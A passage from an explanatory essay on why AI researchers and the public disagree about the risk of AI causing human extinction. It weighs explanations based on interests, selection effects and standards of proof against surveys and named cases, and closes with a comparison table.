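O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Such a stake can easily encourage people to dismiss the risks. A researcher who concludes that her work may help to kill everyone has to give it up, change it or live with that conclusion, and a company that frightens people may lose customers and attract regulators. If this incentive were the main cause of the disagreement, laboratory staff would worry least, university researchers would worry more, and the public would worry most because it has the least to lose from a ban.

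Some evidence supports this explanation. Almost no researchers in firms told O'Donovan and colleagues that environmental damage was their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. Bengio's account of why he avoided thinking about the danger also fits. But AI Impacts found in 2023 that the typical researcher in industry and the typical researcher in universities both put the risk at 5% or more, and some of the most frightened people work at Anthropic. Hinton and Aidan Gomez had a financial stake in the same company and still disagreed about the danger.

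People can also have a stake in raising alarm. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling customers that the product is powerful. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If every new model needed a $10 million safety test, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the test, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Safety researchers are more likely to find funding if people take the danger seriously. Scientists may also be flattered to think they helped invent something so important.

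If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should have started when companies had something to sell, come mostly from people who profit, and avoided anything that would put customers off. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a long discussion of how to make AI safe in 2001, 14 years before OpenAI existed. Hawking and Russell had no chatbot to sell in 2014. Hinton and Jacob Coxon left their jobs. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

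People who resign may have other motives, such as wanting attention or resenting their employer. A safety researcher who worked on the subject before the companies existed may have a reputation to protect. These motives are a reason to check their claims, but they don't show that the warnings began as marketing. A company may well repeat a sincere warning because doing so is good for business, and its founders may believe the warning too, as some of Anthropic's did before the company existed.

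The argument about rules is harder to assess. The slowdown Dario Amodei called for could hurt a leading company such as Anthropic more than its rivals, or it could help the leader by keeping its rivals behind it. A useful test would be whether such a company still supports a rule that hurts it more than its competitors, which its general statements about safety can't show.

Interests explain the public's fear for jobs better than its fear of extinction. Horowitz and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept AI for tasks they were used to doing themselves, while people who already used ride-sharing apps were more positive about self-driving cars. They attribute this to people's willingness to hand over control, not to lost wages. A truck driver could object to driverless trucks because he doesn't want to hand over control and because he would lose wages, but neither reason would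 lead him to expect human extinction.

### How people come to be in a group

Two groups can also differ because of who joins them, even if membership changes nobody's mind. If selection were the main reason that leading researchers seem worried and academics calm, the difference should be large among people who volunteer or are picked for their opinions, and smaller when both groups are surveyed without regard to opinion.

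Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 1,000 of them are very worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into safety research, 290 people will work on safety, and 200 of them (69%) will be very worried. Only about 8% of the 9,710 researchers who stay in other areas will be very worried. A journalist comparing the two groups might conclude that studying safety makes people afraid, though nobody in this example changed their mind. Krueger is a real example, since he was already worried when he arrived in Montreal.

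The same thing can happen among sceptics. An academic who thinks the fear is silly but harmless has little reason to spend months writing an essay against it, so those who write one are probably more strongly opposed than the typical doubter. Others who are unsure what to think may stay quiet, so readers of the published arguments won't hear from them.

People who sign open letters are selected in another way. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, notes that more than 300 AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had written papers in AI and related areas since 2020, which would make the signatories about one in 550 of them. If half of the field puts the risk at 10% or more, as in AI Impacts' latest survey, nearly everyone who might have agreed with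 the statement didn't sign it, so the short list doesn't show that worry is rare.

Journalists also choose whom to quote and which of their statements to use. The supplement to Soares's book says that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%. Most news reports in September 2026 used 10%. "Independent" presumably means before he allows for what other experts think, so both numbers may be honest reports of his views, but readers will get a very different idea of those views depending on which number they see.

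Collins complained in Physics Today that journalists now think every scientific story has to be balanced. Suppose eight of ten researchers put the risk between 2% and 10%, one says 80% and one says zero. A reporter who wants balance may quote only the last two and leave out the eight who are moderately worried. Scott Alexander thought that in 2015 journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, while in September 2026 the headlines went to people who were afraid. O'Donovan and colleagues also say that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, but their survey didn't measure whom the newspapers quoted.

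The surveys support this explanation best. The most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave much the same answers as ordinary researchers gave in AI Impacts's, even though open letters and interviews make leading researchers seem far more frightened than the rest. However, the most-cited researchers could still choose whether to reply.

Selection can explain why groups differ, but not why Bengio changed his mind or why LeCun hasn't. It also explains little about public opinion, because pollsters try to survey ordinary people rather than people with strong views. The wording of the questions probably affects poll results more than who answers them.

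### Two people who both say 2%

People also disagree about how much evidence they need. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept. He thought this decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

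Being cautious about a prediction can therefore be the opposite of being cautious about a danger. Yudkowsky explained this in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. Someone cautiously estimating the bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer who has to keep it standing assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

Suppose Nadia and Joe both put the chance that AI will kill everyone this century at 2%. Nadia, who reviews scientific papers for a journal, would never accept a claim that was 98% likely to be false, so she tells a reporter that there is no good reason to believe AI will cause human extinction. Joe, who inspects dams, would not let people live below a dam with a 2% chance of bursting, so he tells the same reporter that the danger is intolerable. The reporter writes that experts are bitterly divided over whether AI will kill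 us. But Nadia and Joe agree on how likely that is, and they gave different answers because she was considering what to believe and he was considering what to do.

Joe could support his view with arithmetic. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone dying means 160 million expected deaths. If a $100 billion safety programme cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would prevent 40 million of them, for $2,500 each. Rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent a road death.

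But Joe also needs evidence that the programme would work. If it cut the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, it would prevent 80 expected deaths at more than a billion dollars each. The programme might even cause deaths by delaying useful medicines. Engineers know how to strengthen a dam, so Nadia could accept Joe's reasoning about dams and still oppose the programme because she doubts that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safer.

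Both are also easy to misunderstand. Nadia hasn't said that AI is safe, since a 98% chance of survival is not good enough for most things people care about, and Joe hasn't said that extinction is likely. A reader who makes either mistake will think they disagree much more than they do.

If different standards were the main cause of the disagreement, academics, safety researchers and the public would give similar probabilities but react to them differently. Academics would withhold belief, while safety researchers, and perhaps members of the public thinking about their own families, would want to act. This explanation fits the two large researcher surveys, in which many researchers give extinction a substantial probability but few name it as their greatest worry. It also fits Heidy Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to governments acting on probabilities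 that nobody can justify. It helps explain why people draw opposite lessons from our poor understanding of intelligence, which is a reason both to withhold belief and to leave a margin of safety.

This explanation doesn't account for disagreements about the probability itself, such as the gap that remained after eight weeks of discussion in the 2023 forecasting study. LeCun is calmer than Hinton because he thinks the danger is remote, not because he reacts differently to the same 10% estimate. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, so he would be alarmed even if he tolerated far more risk than a dam inspector does.

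The laughter in Montreal doesn't fit this explanation either. A scientist who won't believe in a danger without proof shouldn't rule it out without proof, but Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng went beyond withholding belief when they said dangerous AI was centuries away. Eric Horvitz is a better example of someone applying both standards, since he doubted the most dramatic scenarios but still wanted people to prepare.

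In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the typical member of the public gave lower odds of a serious AI disaster than the typical expert did. Yet most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Together, these results could mean that the public needs less evidence before it supports caution, but they come from different people, so they are only suggestive.

### The cases compared

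In this table, "fit" means that a case turned out as the explanation predicts. A fit doesn't prove that the explanation is the cause, and a case can fit several explanations.

| Case | Distance | Interests | Selection | Standards of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to Hawking, 2014–16 | Misfit: Brooks and Ng were insiders and very sure | Fit: some critics feared for investment | Untested: nobody counted whom journalists quoted | Fit for Horvitz, misfit for Brooks and Ng |
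| The Montreal laboratory | Fit for doubt about the technology, misfit for fear | Fit: Bengio's account of pride in his work | Fit for Krueger, untested for the others | Misfit: people mocked the claim instead of withholding judgement |
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun | Misfit: equally close, with opposite views | Misfit: a shared stake did not stop Hinton and Gomez from disagreeing | Misfit: it can't explain one person's change of mind | Misfit: they disagree about the danger itself |
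| The two large researcher surveys | Untested: no measure of certainty by distance | Fit for some answers in the UCL survey, misfit for AI Impacts' risk estimates | Fit: the most-cited researchers resemble the rest | Fit: many see a large risk but name another worry |
| Sceptical academics | Misfit: they are not committed users | Untested | Untested: nobody knows how they differ from academics who publish nothing on the subject | Fit for Khlaaf, Narayanan and Kapoor |
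| The 2023 forecasting study | Untested | Untested | Fit: the organisers chose people who disagreed | Misfit: the probabilities were far apart |
| Warnings from laboratory staff, 2026 | Fit for Hubinger's doubts about control, misfit for the most certain predictions | Misfit for Coxon and Hubinger, untested for the companies' views on rules | Fit: people with something to say were more likely to speak | Misfit for the highest estimates |
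| Polls of the American public | Misfit: people who say they know more about AI worry more about extinction | Fit for jobs, misfit for extinction | Misfit: pollsters don't choose people for their opinions | Untested: the relevant answers come from different people |
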